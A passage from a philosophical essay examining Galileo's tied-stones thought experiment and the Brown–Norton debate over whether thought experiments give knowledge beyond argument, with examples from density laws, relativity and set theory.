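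The argument also works without the equal case, for anyone who distrusts it. Suppose that a one-pound stone falls at a speed of four and a two-pound stone at a speed of eight. Joined together, they weigh three pounds and fall at a speed in between, say six. Adding a one-pound stone gives a four-pound body that falls at a speed between four and six, say five. Adding another one-pound stone gives a five-pound body that falls at a speed below five. But we can also make a five-pound body by joining the three-pound body to a two-pound stone, and that body falls at a speed above six. By 8a the two five-pound bodies fall at the same speed, which is a contradiction. The contradiction arises whatever intermediate values we use in place of six and five. If the one-pound stone is faster than the two-pound stone, the same reasoning works with the inequalities reversed.

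This is a reductio like Galileo's, and it comes close to what Schrenk sought in a footnote. It shows that no stone falls faster or slower than a stone of twice its weight, and longer versions of the argument extend this to every other whole multiple. It also refutes the rule that speed increases with weight up to ten pounds and then decreases. Given 8a, the argument doesn't need the strong assumption about uniformity, so its success depends on whether 8a is true.

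It is false in air. Norton imagines a parachute of thin gold leaf tied to a gold nugget. The parachute slows the nugget, and the two fall at an intermediate speed. A single nugget of the same total weight would fall faster, which is no contradiction because the two bodies differ in shape. Shape also matters for the lead balls in a thick liquid, where the tied pair and the ball cast from both weigh the same but sink at speeds of 6.3 and 9.8. Norton concludes, in a passage El Skaf quotes, that the last step is at worst "a fallacious inference to a falsehood". At best it is valid for special cases, such as very heavy, compact objects in a very thin medium.

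The step is tempting partly because Simplicio can't object to 8a. If speed is proportional to weight, then it depends only on weight, so anyone who accepts Aristotle's law, as Simplicio states it, must also accept 8a. Salviati may therefore use 8a to refute the law. But refuting the law removes the only support 8a had in the conversation, so Salviati then needs another reason to believe it.

That reason would have to come from experience, as the support for the averaging premise does. The continuity assumption in step 5 can't be tested directly, because no balance is exact enough to tell √2 pounds from a nearby fraction. Physicists accept it because they have never measured a sudden jump of that kind. But 8a already assumes most of the law of equal speeds, because to know that speed depends only on weight, we would have to know that colour, shape, temperature and material make no difference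 to how fast things fall.

According to El Skaf, Norton takes 8a to amount to assuming a vacuum. A vacuum removes the effect of shape, because there is no air for the gold leaf to catch. But place still matters, since gravity weakens with height and a stone dropped from high above the earth accelerates a little less than one dropped near the ground. Above all, we can't tell just by imagining a vacuum whether lead and cork would fall equally fast in it.

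El Skaf goes further and says that even with 8a, bodies might fall in proportion to their specific weights. That is true only if we apply 8a within one material at a time. The derivation then shows that all lead bodies fall at the same speed and all cork bodies fall at the same speed, but these two speeds may differ. If 8a holds for all bodies, a small lead ball and a large cork ball of the same weight must fall equally fast, so density makes no difference. Brown's unrestricted conclusion needs this second version, which assumes what Sagredo found hard to believe.

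### Additive properties and density

Brown thinks that the thought experiment applies to far more than weight. Suppose that bodies fall because of some property X, and that more X means a faster fall. If X is additive (Brown's word is "extensive"), two bodies with different amounts of X have more of it when joined than either has alone, so the pair should fall faster than either. But the slower body also drags on the faster one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the faster body alone. Brown concludes that any theory like Aristotle's that is based on an additive property will fail in the same way, and invites readers to try volume and height.

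The argument works for volume just as it did for weight. It also refutes the rule that taller bodies fall faster, even though two bodies joined side by side are only as tall as the taller one. The rule implies that the pair falls as fast as the taller body alone, but the shorter body should slow the pair down. So X need not be additive. The argument works as long as a joined body always has at least as much X as the part with more of it.

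Brown makes an exception for colour. Red things might have fallen faster than blue ones, and the thought experiment could not have refuted that rule, because sticking two red things together doesn't make one redder thing. Brown uses the example to show that the law of equal speeds is not a truth of logic, but it also shows how much the refutation leaves open. This is consistent with Brown's position, since Brown does not claim to deduce the new law from the failure of the old one. But whatever makes equal speeds obvious has to rule out an effect of colour, and the thought experiment with the stones on the string does not.

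A law about colour is only a philosopher's example, but density is a serious rival to weight, and it escapes for a similar reason. If the bodies have weights w₁ and w₂ and volumes V₁ and V₂, the density of the joined body is

(w₁ + w₂) / (V₁ + V₂),

which lies between w₁/V₁ and w₂/V₂ whenever those differ. Tie a body of density 8 to a body of density 6 and the same size, and the pair has a density of 7. If denser bodies fall faster, the pair should fall faster than the lighter material and more slowly than the denser one. The averaging premise gives the same result, so there is no contradiction to derive. Nor does it matter exactly how speed depends on density. It could grow in proportion to density or with the square root of density, it could steadily decrease, or it could stay the same, and in every case the speed of the pair would never fall outside the two separate speeds.

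This limits Brown's extension considerably. Weight and volume are both additive, so the thought experiment can refute a law that makes speed depend on either alone, but not a law that makes it depend on their ratio. Nor can it refute the true law about electric charge in Levinas's example, which likewise concerns a ratio, the charge for a given mass. In Newtonian mechanics, a body's acceleration is also a ratio, the force on it divided by its mass. Lead and cork fall together in a vacuum because gravity pulls on both in proportion to their mass. If gravity pulled slightly harder on each gram of lead, a lead ball tied to a cork ball would fall at a speed between those of the two balls falling separately.

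Brown mentions one proposal of this sort. Some physicists suggested a "fifth force", a small correction to gravity that would make bodies of different chemical composition fall at slightly different rates. Brown leaves the reader to work out whether Galileo's argument applies, and asks whether being made of aluminium is an additive property. It is not, since two pieces of aluminium together are no more made of aluminium than one piece is. Galileo's argument about tied stones therefore can't refute the fifth force. Physicists had to look for it with sensitive instruments, and they have not found it.

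### The law that Galileo held in 1590

Galileo himself once accepted both the thought experiment and a law that makes speed of fall depend on density. He did so in *De Motu* ("On Motion"), a manuscript from about 1590 that he never published. In it he ridicules the view that a large piece of gold falls faster than a small one, in proportion to its size. He asks who would believe that if two stones were thrown from a high tower, one twice the size of the other, the larger could reach the ground when the smaller was only halfway down.

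Most of Galileo's reasons for equal speeds within one material come from things that float. A large wooden beam and a chip of the same wood both float in water. If the water gradually became lighter until the wood began to sink, Galileo thinks nobody would expect the beam to go down sooner or faster than the chip. The reason, according to Palmieri, is that each piece has to displace its own volume of water, and the ratio of its weight to the weight of that water is the same for both. Galileo then imagines a lump of wax mixed with just enough sand to make it sink. It would be absurd to expect a hundredth part of the lump to sink a hundred times more slowly than the whole. A third comparison is with a balance that carries equal loads. A small extra weight makes one side go down, but no faster with large loads than with small ones.

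Galileo introduces the joined bodies only then, as a further argument to confirm what he has already said. Palmieri considers this first version only a reductio at the end of a longer line of reasoning. Galileo concludes that bodies of one material have no cause in themselves to fall at unequal speeds, and sets shape aside as an accidental cause. So even the restricted claim did not rest on the refutation alone, because Galileo also had a positive account of why size should not matter, which came from Archimedes' theory of floating bodies.

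The same account led Galileo to say that a body's material does affect its speed of fall. A body sinks with a force equal to its own weight minus the weight of an equal volume of the medium, and Galileo took its speed to be proportional to that difference. Suppose that two bodies of the same size weigh 8 and 6, and that an equal volume of the medium weighs 4. The bodies fall with speeds of 4 and 2 in the medium, and with speeds of 8 and 6 in a void, which weighs nothing. Galileo also gives the example of a body that weighs 1000. It falls with a speed of 999 in a medium where an equal volume weighs 1, and would reach 1000 only in a void.

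Galileo subtracted rather than divided because some bodies float. Aristotle's rule for different media, as Galileo understood it, divides a body's speed by the density of the medium, which never gives a speed of zero. In the dialogue of 1638, Salviati uses this against Simplicio, who has agreed that water is ten times as dense as air and that a certain wooden ball falls through air with a speed of twenty. By Aristotle's rule the ball should sink in water with a speed of two, but it floats. Some heavier ball does sink in water with a speed of two. By the same rule, this ball should fall through air with a speed of twenty, as fast as the wooden one, which contradicts the rule that heavier bodies fall faster. Subtraction can give a speed of zero, for a body that hangs still, or a negative speed, for one that rises.

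The law of 1590 is consistent with the thought experiment, as El Skaf points out, and Galileo held both. If the bodies that weigh 8 and 6 are tied together, the pair weighs 14 and has twice the volume of either body, so it averages 7 for the volume of one body. In the medium that weighs 4, the law gives the pair a speed of 3, between the separate bodies' speeds of 4 and 2. In a void it gives the pair a speed of 7, between their speeds of 8 and 6.

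Giambattista Benedetti, an Italian mathematician, had published an argument similar to Galileo's in 1553, in which two equal bricks fall first separately and then joined. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell reports that in 1585 Benedetti reasoned that bodies of different sizes fall equally fast, but kept Aristotle's view that bodies of different densities do not. So although Benedetti and the young Galileo had both seen what follows from joining two bodies, neither found it obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed.

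According to Galileo, Aristotle had also considered the idea of equal speeds. Aristotle argued that in a void there would be nothing for a heavy body to cut through more forcefully than a light one, so all bodies would fall equally fast. He thought this was impossible and concluded that there could be no void. Galileo complained in *De Motu* that Aristotle had not shown what was absurd about it. Palmieri wonders whether Galileo was already beginning to doubt the law in his own manuscript. Aristotle's reductio ended in a statement that later physicists accepted as true, which is a good reason to check the "unacceptable result" of any such argument.

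This history also explains the condition about specific gravity in the dialogue. The historian Alexandre Koyré found the condition extremely curious because he thought specific gravity had nothing to do with the reasoning. El Skaf replies that Galileo was removing possible causes one at a time, weight first and density later. Galileo took density seriously as a possible cause because he had once believed in it. Palmieri finds that Galileo always regarded the thought experiment as conclusive only for bodies of the same specific gravity.

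### The two arguments of 1638

Galileo's law of fall changed between 1590 and 1638, although the thought experiment changed little. In the 1638 dialogue, Salviati claims that all bodies fall at the same speed in a vacuum, and he argues for this separately, some pages after the thought experiment with the stones.

One argument compares the same bodies in thinner and thinner media. In mercury, gold sinks but the other metals Salviati considers float. In water, a marble egg sinks a hundred times faster than a hen's egg, but after both fall twenty cubits through air, one is less than four finger-breadths ahead of the other. A gold ball falling a hundred cubits through air also gets less than four finger-breadths ahead of a copper one. The difference in speed shrinks as the medium gets thinner, so Salviati thinks it "highly probable" that the difference would vanish with no medium at all.

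El Skaf and Palmieri object that the law of 1590 also makes the difference shrink. In El Skaf's notation, the old law made speed proportional to W_b − W_m, where W_b is the specific weight of the body and W_m that of the medium. The new law is

V = V₀ (W_b − W_m) / W_b,

where V₀ is the speed that all bodies share in a vacuum. For the bodies that weigh 8 and 6, the two laws give the following results.

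| Weight of an equal volume of the medium | Speed of the denser body divided by that of the other, law of 1590 | The same ratio, law of 1638 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| 0 (vacuum) | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Both ratios decrease as the medium gets thinner, so we can't decide between the laws from the trend alone, but we can from the size of the difference. El Skaf seems to me too generous to the old law on this point.

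Gold is a little more than twice as dense as copper. By the law of 1590, in a fall of a hundred cubits, the copper ball should still have more than fifty cubits to fall when the gold ball lands, but Salviati reports a gap of less than four finger-breadths. The observation can't exclude an effect of density too small to notice over that distance, so "highly probable" is a fair description of the conclusion it supports.

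Salviati's other argument is about how the difference in speed between falling bodies grows during a fall. He compares an inflated bladder with a mass of lead of the same size. Over four or six cubits, he says, the lead does not travel even twice as fast as the bladder, although by Aristotle's rule it should travel a thousand times as fast. Simplicio answers that the lead will pull further ahead in a longer fall. Salviati agrees that over a very great distance the lead might cover a hundred miles while the bladder covers one. But the specific weights of lead and bladder stay the same all the way down. If they caused the difference in speed, the ratio between the distances should stay the same too, but it keeps increasing. Salviati concludes that the resistance of the medium causes the difference, and that without resistance all bodies would fall equally fast.

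Simplicio reasonably replies that the medium does not change during the fall either, so by the same reasoning it can't be the cause. Salviati answers that the medium's resistance changes even though the medium does not. A body that is speeding up has to push the air aside more and more quickly, so the resistance grows until the body reaches its terminal speed. A light bladder stops accelerating early and the lead much later, which is why the gap between them widens.

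Strictly, the growing ratio shows only that density is not the whole cause. Density might give the lead a fixed advantage from the start, with air resistance adding a second advantage that grows. The short falls count against this, because a fixed advantage would already be there in the first few cubits. The reasoning is clearer in the *Postils to Rocco*, where Galileo says that a gold sphere and a cork sphere of the same size, dropped through air from 100 braccia (a braccio is roughly an arm's length), land two or three braccia apart, but that from one or two braccia the difference disappears. If gold were faster because of its weight alone, it should outpace cork in the ratio of their weights even over the shortest drop. Palmieri leaves open whether Galileo performed these tests.

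Because a very short fall is hard to time, Galileo used pendulums with bobs of different materials. Each swing is a fall through a small height, and a pendulum repeats it many times, so a difference too small to see in one fall would add up until it was easy to observe.

Camilleri (2015), in *Knowing what would happen*, separates two kinds of reasoning in Galileo's thought experiments that commentators often treat as one. In the first, which includes the tied stones, Galileo exposes a contradiction and expects the reader to feel that things could not be otherwise. In the second, which includes the fall of different materials in a vacuum, he extrapolates from real cases that come closer and closer to an ideal one, and claims only that the result is probable. Having reached equal speeds in this second way, Galileo then assumed them in order to work out how fast bodies fall through real media,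 in a passage quoted in *The Velocity of Fall in a Medium*, a page from IMSS, the history of science museum in Florence.

In the dialogue, many digressions separate the discussion of the stones from that of the vacuum, so readers can easily miss how much work lay between them. Galileo had set out the steps in order in the *Postils*, where he wrote that he had first become convinced by reasoning that bodies of the same specific gravity fall equally fast. He described extending this to wood, lead, cork and gold as overcoming the hardest obstacle ("spuntar lo scoglio più duro"). He called his grounds for the extension conjectures, since an experiment in a real vacuum might turn out to be impossible.

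## Where the positive knowledge would come from

Galileo offered conjectures, but Brown thinks that anyone who follows the argument about the tied stones can simply see that all bodies fall equally fast. Norton replies that anyone who reaches this conclusion has used a further premise, such as assumption 8a (that speed depends only on weight). Brown and Norton reached their positions independently in 1986, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later writers place themselves between the two.

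### Seeing a law of nature

Brown claims that Galileo's argument uses no new data to replace Aristotle's law with the law that all bodies fall at the same speed. He also claims that the new law is not a truth of logic. In an earlier book, which Norton quotes, Brown further denies that anyone can deduce the new law from what was already known, so old data could not be its source either. If all of these claims are right, we know the law neither from observation nor by logic. Brown calls such knowledge a priori, meaning that it does not rest on sense experience.

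Brown turns to mathematics to explain how we could have such positive knowledge. The logician Kurt Gödel held that sets exist independently of us and that we have "something like a perception" of them, because the axioms about them strike us as true. This is a form of Platonism, the view that abstract things are real and that the mind can grasp them. Brown extends it to laws of nature, a position that Grundmann (2015) calls Epistemological Platonism in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*.

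The extension depends on what a law is. David Hume thought that a law is only a regularity that people have noticed and come to expect. But suppose that every book ever kept in Bob's office happens to be in English. Anyone who noticed this would come to expect it, yet it is hardly a law of nature. David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley each proposed instead that a law is a link between properties. If it is a law that ravens are black, then being a raven necessitates being black. Armstrong writes N(F, G) when being F necessitates being G. The link guarantees the regularity, but a regularity can exist without a link, as in Bob's office. The link is also contingent, so in another possible world being F might necessitate something other than being G. In Tooley's version, which Brown prefers, properties exist outside space and time, so a law is abstract, much as a number is.

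Brown's argument then runs as follows:

1. We can perceive some abstract things, because mathematicians perceive mathematical objects.
2. Laws of nature are abstract things.
3. So we may be able to perceive laws of nature.
4. In thought experiments we seem to have special access to the facts of nature.
5. So some thought experiments may allow us to perceive laws.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, and because laws are contingent, it is less likely than the comparison with mathematics suggests. Two and three make five in every possible world, so a mathematician does not need to find out which world this is. But on Brown's account, other laws of fall hold in other worlds. People there could imagine the same stones and string, and it is hard to see why they would learn a different law from the same imagined scene.

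Brown accepts that our perception of laws can mislead us, as mathematical intuition can, so he does not claim that such knowledge is certain. Mathematicians once found it obvious that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell showed that this was false by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. If Brown is right, a refutation can lead to a new law without any added premise. But we can't tell whether we have perceived a law by how obvious it seems, since Benedetti and the young Galileo both imagined joined bodies and found a different law convincing.

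### Transforming what we already know

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, gives three reasons to think that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. One is that thinking alone can't supply knowledge of the world and can only transform what we already know. We should trust the result only if the transformation preserves truth, as deduction does, or makes truth likely, as good induction does. Knowledge of the world can enter as a stated premise or as something we take for granted, such as the fact that nobody has ever reached the end of space. Since Brown denies that all knowledge of the world comes from experience, this reason can't settle their dispute.

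Norton also supports his view by pointing out that every scientific thought experiment he has examined, including several that other philosophers offered as counterexamples, was easy to rewrite as an argument. A single thought experiment that could not be rewritten this way would refute this part of his view.

The remaining reason doesn't assume that knowledge comes from experience. Thought experiments sometimes give false results, yet we believe that we can use them reliably, so some mark must separate the good ones from the bad. The mark must be in the text, not the author's reputation, because a reader can judge a thought experiment from its text alone. But many details of the text don't matter. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift, which could be made of wood, steel or brass. So a good thought experiment has a structure that it shares with other good ones, and details that we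 can change freely. Norton calls any system of such structures a logic, and concludes that a reliable thought experiment must be an argument, or something we can rewrite as one.

One might object that a method can be reliable even if nobody can say what distinguishes its successes from its failures. Brown mentions people who can tell male from female day-old chicks without knowing what cues they are using. We trust them because they turn out to be right when the chicks grow up. Norton accepts that an oracle with a long record of success would deserve trust for the same reason, but points out that thought experiments have no such record. Supporters of almost every scientific theory, true or false, have found thought experiments in its favour.

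The argument from reliability proves less than it seems to, because Norton's idea of a logic is so broad. Some psychologists think that people reason with mental models, small pictures or layouts in the mind, rather than with sentences. If we are told that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of it, we picture the three in a row and can tell that the fork is to the left of the knife. Norton counts this as logic too, because any three objects could fill the places. Almost any systematic way of thinking would then qualify as argument. But Norton's view still implies that anyone who draws a new law from a refutation must be relying on premises that support that law, and other people can ask what those premises are and how we know them.

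### A rotor that lifts without turning

Norton proposes a test for any account of thought experiments. When one thought experiment supports a result and another supports its opposite, the account should be able to explain what went wrong in at least one of them. Knowing from elsewhere that its result is false isn't enough.

One of Norton's pairs concerns a helicopter. Its rotor drives a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. Now double the radius of the rotor. It sweeps four times the area, so at the same air speed it would move 4m of air each second and produce four times the lift. To bring the lift back down, halve the speed at which the rotor turns, and assume that its blades are shaped so that the air speed halves as well. The rotor then moves 2m of air each second at speed v/2, and the lift is

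2m × v/2 = mv,

which is what it was at the start. The power needed is the energy of the air moved each second, half its mass times the square of its speed, so it falls by half. We can repeat the two steps as often as we like.

| Doublings | Radius | Air speed | Air moved per second | Lift | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | v | m | mv | P |
| 1 | 2 | v/2 | 2m | mv | P/2 |
| 2 | 4 | v/4 | 4m | mv | P/4 |
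| 10 | 1,024 | v/1,024 | 1,024m | mv | P/1,024 |

After infinitely many doublings, we have an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn, uses no power and still produces the original lift. But if the rotor isn't turning to begin with, it produces no lift, and doubling its size doesn't change that. After infinitely many doublings, we again have an infinitely large rotor at rest, but this one produces no lift.

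Norton finds the fault in the assumption that endlessly doubling a turning rotor leads to a physically possible system. Lift needs a current of air, and in the limit there is none. The calculation is correct for every finite rotor, but it is a mistake to apply its result to the infinite one. We would make the same mistake if we kept doubling a rectangle's length and halving its width, and concluded from its constant area that the limit, a line with no width, has that area too.

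Galileo's argument from thinner and thinner media to a vacuum also moves from a series of cases to a limit he could not produce. Unlike in the rotor argument, there was good reason to expect nothing strange at the limit. That reason is about air and falling bodies, so no one can get it just by imagining the series.

On Brown's account, one of the two perceptions of the rotor must have been faulty, just as our eyes sometimes deceive us. But we soon learn when to be careful about what we see. Covering one eye spoils our sense of depth, weak light makes things harder to see, and things get clearer as we approach them. Norton points out that we know nothing comparable about perceiving laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we could find similar rules, since people who are drunk or inattentive are unlikely to perceive anything of philosophical value. Even if that is true, sober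 and attentive readers can find both arguments about the rotor persuasive. To say which argument fails, Brown would have to point to the assumption about the limit, which is Norton's method.

### A refutation that suggests the wrong replacement

Another of Norton's examples bears directly on whether a refutation can establish a new theory. It concerns special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, in which a moving rod contracts along its direction of motion. In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) asks us to imagine cutting a long rod out of a flat metal plate, leaving a slot that the rod fits exactly. Far out in space, we place the rod above the plate and off to one side, then send it at a slant towards the slot, keeping it parallel to the plate.

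Seen from the plate, the rod is moving partly along its own length, so it contracts to less than the length of the slot and passes through easily. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod can't pass. These can't both be true. The natural way to resolve the contradiction is to say that motion doesn't change length, because then the rod fits the slot from both points of view.

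This thought experiment has the form that Brown calls Platonic, because it appears to destroy one theory and establish another in the same step. But the new theory is false, because moving rods do contract. The mistake was to assume that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. If they are parallel as seen from the plate, both ends of the rod reach the plate at the same moment. In relativity, events that are simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another moving past. Seen from the rod, one end goes through before the other, so the slot is tilted, and the rod slips through at an angle even though the slot is shorter than the rod.

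We overlook this premise because everything in our experience supports it, and we blame contraction because the story is about contraction. Gendler argued in 1998 that imagining particular stones helps us give up the right belief. Norton also uses the example against this argument, because imagining the rod and the slot leads almost everyone to give up the wrong belief.

The example is also a little awkward for Norton, because writing the thought experiment out as an argument doesn't tell us that the assumption about parallel lines is false. We need relativity to find that out. But the written argument does give us a list of premises to check, and someone who has simply "seen" that rods don't contract has no such list.

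### Whether a possible argument is the real one

Norton has successfully reconstructed thought experiments as arguments. Brown replies that even if we could do this for every thought experiment, the argument might not be what convinced us or what justified our belief. He compares this to judging which of two people is bigger, which we do by looking at them. If a philosopher claimed that we really do it by counting molecules, and showed that the person we call bigger always has more molecules, we would still say that we judged by looking.

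Norton answers that the match would be a strange coincidence. If a clairvoyant's predictions never went beyond what is printed in a school yearbook, we would suspect that the clairvoyant had read it. If thought experiments never establish more than arguments can, the simplest explanation is that they are arguments. That seems reasonable, but it is a psychological claim, and Norton admits that it may be prudent to leave it to psychologists. His more important claim for positive conclusions is that we are justified in believing a result only as far as the reconstructed argument supports it. To refute that, Brown needs a thought experiment that justifies a belief when no argument does.

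One candidate is a picture that proves a formula for the sum of the whole numbers up to n:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2.

The sum 1 + 2 + ... + n can be drawn as a staircase of squares, with one square in the first column, two in the second, and so on up to n. A diagonal line cuts the staircase into a large triangle, which is half of an n-by-n square, and n small triangles, each half of a small square, so the sum is n²/2 + n/2. The usual proof of this formula is by mathematical induction, which shows that it holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Brown has asked audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture. About half say yes, and the other half are just as sure that they don't.

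The disagreement matters less than Brown suggests, because Norton does not need the hidden argument to be induction. Adding up the areas of the triangles is an argument too, and the picture makes it easy to follow. The picture shows only one value of n, but a reader can see that the same cut would work for any number of columns.

Michael Bishop raises a different objection, based on an imaginary clock in a box that Einstein and Bohr argued over. They reached different results, and Bishop concludes that a single thought experiment can correspond to two arguments, so it can't be identical with either. Norton replies that there were two similar thought experiments, because Einstein set the box in the space and time of classical physics and Bohr set it in those of relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that the two men would then have been talking past each other.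 But they shared most of their premises and differed over one, which is an ordinary disagreement, and Einstein had to accept Bohr's premise because relativity was his own theory.

### Two darts and the continuum hypothesis

Brown's most ambitious example comes from the theory of infinite sets. A set is countable if it is finite or if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The whole numbers are countable, but the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, are not. The continuum hypothesis is that no uncountable set is smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians have shown that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory.

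In 1986 Christopher Freiling argued against the continuum hypothesis by imagining two darts thrown at random at the line between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis is true, the points on the line can be ordered, though not by size, so that only countably many come before any given point. Suppose one dart hits q and the other hits p. A random dart has no chance of hitting the countable set of points before q, because a countable set takes up no length on the line. So p almost certainly comes after q. But the throws are independent, so we could equally have started with p and concluded that q almost certainly comes after p. They can't each come after the other, so the hypothesis must be false.

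Brown argues that the dart thought experiment can't be a deduction from established premises, because the standard axioms don't settle the question, and that it feels too tight to be induction. If it is neither, it is not an argument at all. Brown suspects, but is not sure, that at some point we perceive the randomness and independence of the darts. Brown adds that only a minority of mathematicians have accepted the result.

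Norton thinks Brown misread what the mathematicians showed. The standard axioms alone can't refute the hypothesis, but they might when combined with a premise about darts. Norton reconstructs the start of such an argument. The chance of hitting a region of a dartboard is proportional to its area, so a dart has no chance of hitting an infinitely thin wire. By analogy, a randomly picked number has no chance of being in a set that takes up no length.

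To refute the hypothesis, Freiling needs what is now called his symmetry axiom. Suppose a rule f assigns to every number x a countable set of numbers, f(x). According to the axiom, there are always two numbers, neither of which is in the set assigned to the other. Norton argues that the darts support only half of this. If we fix x and throw a dart to pick y, then y will almost certainly be outside f(x). But we also need x to be outside f(y). Let f(x) consist of x and every number before it in the special ordering. If y is outside f(x), then y comes after x, so x is in f(y) and the second condition fails.

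Freiling's argument seems to avoid this by treating both throws alike. But "p almost certainly comes after q" holds for each fixed q, and the argument needs it to hold when both points are random. In that case, standard probability theory doesn't assign any probability to the event that p comes after q. Brown knows this, and says that the randomness of real darts is a different notion from the mathematical one. So the example is poor support for the view that intuition can justify what argument can't, because it depends on trusting our intuitions about darts where the mathematical theory gives no answer.

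Even if the darts argument works, it refutes only one answer to how many real numbers there are. Brown notes that the difficulty doesn't arise if there are more real numbers than the hypothesis allows, and infinitely many larger sizes are possible. So Brown's best evidence for intuition comes from a refutation that doesn't tell us what is true instead.

### Reasoning on after a contradiction

Part of Brown's case rests on the principle in classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a stone both falls and does not fall. From "it falls" we can infer "it falls or the moon is made of cheese", and since it doesn't fall, the moon must be made of cheese. According to the logician Rafal Urbaniak, in *Platonism, Dynamic Reasoning, and Galileo on Falling Bodies* (2009), Brown concludes that no sensible kind of reasoning could lead from Galileo's contradiction to a positive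 result, so something other than reasoning must produce that result.

Urbaniak answers by reconstructing Galileo's argument with an adaptive logic, in which a reasoner may withdraw earlier steps when a contradiction appears. In this logic, each premise has a rank that reflects how firmly we hold it. When premises conflict, the reasoner gives up those with the lowest rank, withdraws whatever depended on them and carries on with the rest, so the contradiction can't be used to prove arbitrary claims.

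Suppose we hold three beliefs about the stones very firmly: weights add, speeds average, and speed depends only on weight. We are less sure that heavier bodies fall faster. The four beliefs conflict, so we give up the last. If we also assume that speed does not jump when weight changes slightly, the other three imply a new law, that all bodies fall equally fast. But if we are no surer that speed depends only on weight than that heavier bodies fall faster, we have no reason to keep one belief and give up the other, and equal speeds do not follow.

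This is a good answer to the claim that reasoning must stop at a contradiction. Ordinary logic has an answer too. In a reductio, we drop the supposition that led to the contradiction and can still draw conclusions from everything else. Urbaniak adds a record of why we dropped one premise and not another. The ranking still needs a basis, and Urbaniak warns that we can be wrong to reject the belief we hold less firmly. In the case of the rod and the slot, most people are surer that parallel things look parallel to everyone than that moving rods contract, so the same procedure would lead them to the false conclusion.

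### Experience, concepts and images

The physicist Ernst Mach believed that thought experiments draw on "instinctive knowledge", a store of experience that we have never put into words. We have never seen anything keep moving for ever by itself, so we are sure that Stevin's looped chain won't start to slide. Mach's method is to vary the circumstances in thought and notice what we expect. We know a stone falls when we let go of it. If we imagine raising it higher and higher, as far as the moon, we still expect it to fall, though less strongly. The moon is itself like a great many stones, so perhaps it is falling towards the earth too.

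The moon example leads to a positive idea that is correct. But Norton observes that almost every account of thought experiments can accommodate Mach's account, and he takes the stored experience to supply the premises of an argument. If Mach is right, a positive conclusion is only as good as the experience behind it, and is most reliable when the imagined case resembles what we have experienced before. Nobody has experienced rods moving at close to the speed of light, which helps to explain why instinct fails there.

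Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, believed that thought experiments can change science without new data by exposing confusion in scientists' concepts. Some of Galileo's thought experiments forced Aristotelians to separate average speed from speed at an instant. Suppose that one ball finishes a course in less time, but another is moving faster as it crosses the line. Someone with only one idea of "faster" has to say that each ball is faster than the other. Separating the two kinds of speed removes the contradiction.

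Here the refutation does lead to something new without any observation, but it is a distinction between two kinds of speed and gives no law for either. Kuhn claimed somewhat more. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that thought experiments can "suggest particular ways in which both expectation and theory must henceforth be revised". But a suggested revision still needs support. Norton adds that ordinary arguments can reform concepts too, as Russell's paradox did for sets. The paradox forced mathematicians to give up their old idea of a set, but it did not determine a replacement, and they developed several.

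In 2004 Gendler went beyond her earlier view and argued that picturing a scene can give us new beliefs by something close to observation, without inference. To find out whether a sofa will go round a corner on the stairs, most of us picture turning it rather than state any geometry. This fairly describes how people often think. Norton objects that we can picture impossible things just as vividly. For example, we can picture an electric motor driving a generator that powers the motor and has current to spare, with a meter showing the surplus. The picture doesn't show us that such a machine would create energy from nothing.

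We can therefore learn something from an image only if it changes as the real thing would. Most of us can imagine a sofa this way because we have moved enough furniture. But in Galileo's time nobody had seen lead and cork fall in a vacuum, and people who relied on images from experience would have pictured the cork lagging behind. Quasi-observation may help to explain why we accept that a slow stone holds back a fast one, since we have seen and felt similar things, but it can't establish that all materials fall at the same speed.

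More recently, Binini, Huemer and Molinari have argued that Galileo's thought experiments work through a clash of perspectives. His fictional characters imagine the same scene differently, and readers have to try out a view other than their own and assess it critically. This account fits a dialogue in which Simplicio objects at almost every step, and it explains how readers can come to doubt a law they had always taken for granted. But readers who find Salviati's view better than Simplicio's have compared only two views, and Galileo's own theory of 1590 was a third.

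### What a thought experiment leaves out

In *Thought Experiments and the Belief in Phenomena*, McAllister (2004) argues that thought experiments are evidence only for people who assume that stable patterns lie behind actual events and that science should look for these patterns. McAllister calls the patterns phenomena, and everything else that affects an event an accident. When a ball falls, free fall is the phenomenon, and the wind, the air resistance and the shape of the ball are accidents. In real experiments, Galileo polished bronze balls and smoothed the grooves they rolled in to reduce the accidents as far as possible. McAllister sees thought experiments as a continuation of this work, taken to the point where no apparatus is left.

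Not every field shares these assumptions. A military historian who believes that rational commanders behave in regular ways can ask what a general would have done with better information, but an art historian who regards each work as unique has no basis for asking what a painter would have done in another century. According to McAllister, Aristotelians were also entitled to answer Galileo's imagined falls with reports of real ones, because they wanted to explain what happens in ordinary circumstances. Norton replies that Aristotle used thought experiments too. In one, Aristotle imagines adding a weight many times that of the earth to one side of the earth and works out how everything would move. McAllister classes most such passages as reasoning from hypotheses and analogies.

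McAllister seems right about the positive half of Galileo's argument and wrong about the refutation. McAllister says the argument can't show Aristotle's account to be incorrect, because heavier bodies do fall faster in everyday conditions. But the tied stones refute the rule that heavier bodies always fall faster, even for falls in ordinary air, so an Aristotelian who cares only about real falls has to accept the refutation. The new law of equal speeds, however, does not hold in air. It describes free fall without its accidents, so only someone who thinks such a thing exists has a reason to accept it. McAllister also says the conclusion holds only if speed depends on total mass alone, which is close to the assumption that Norton identified.

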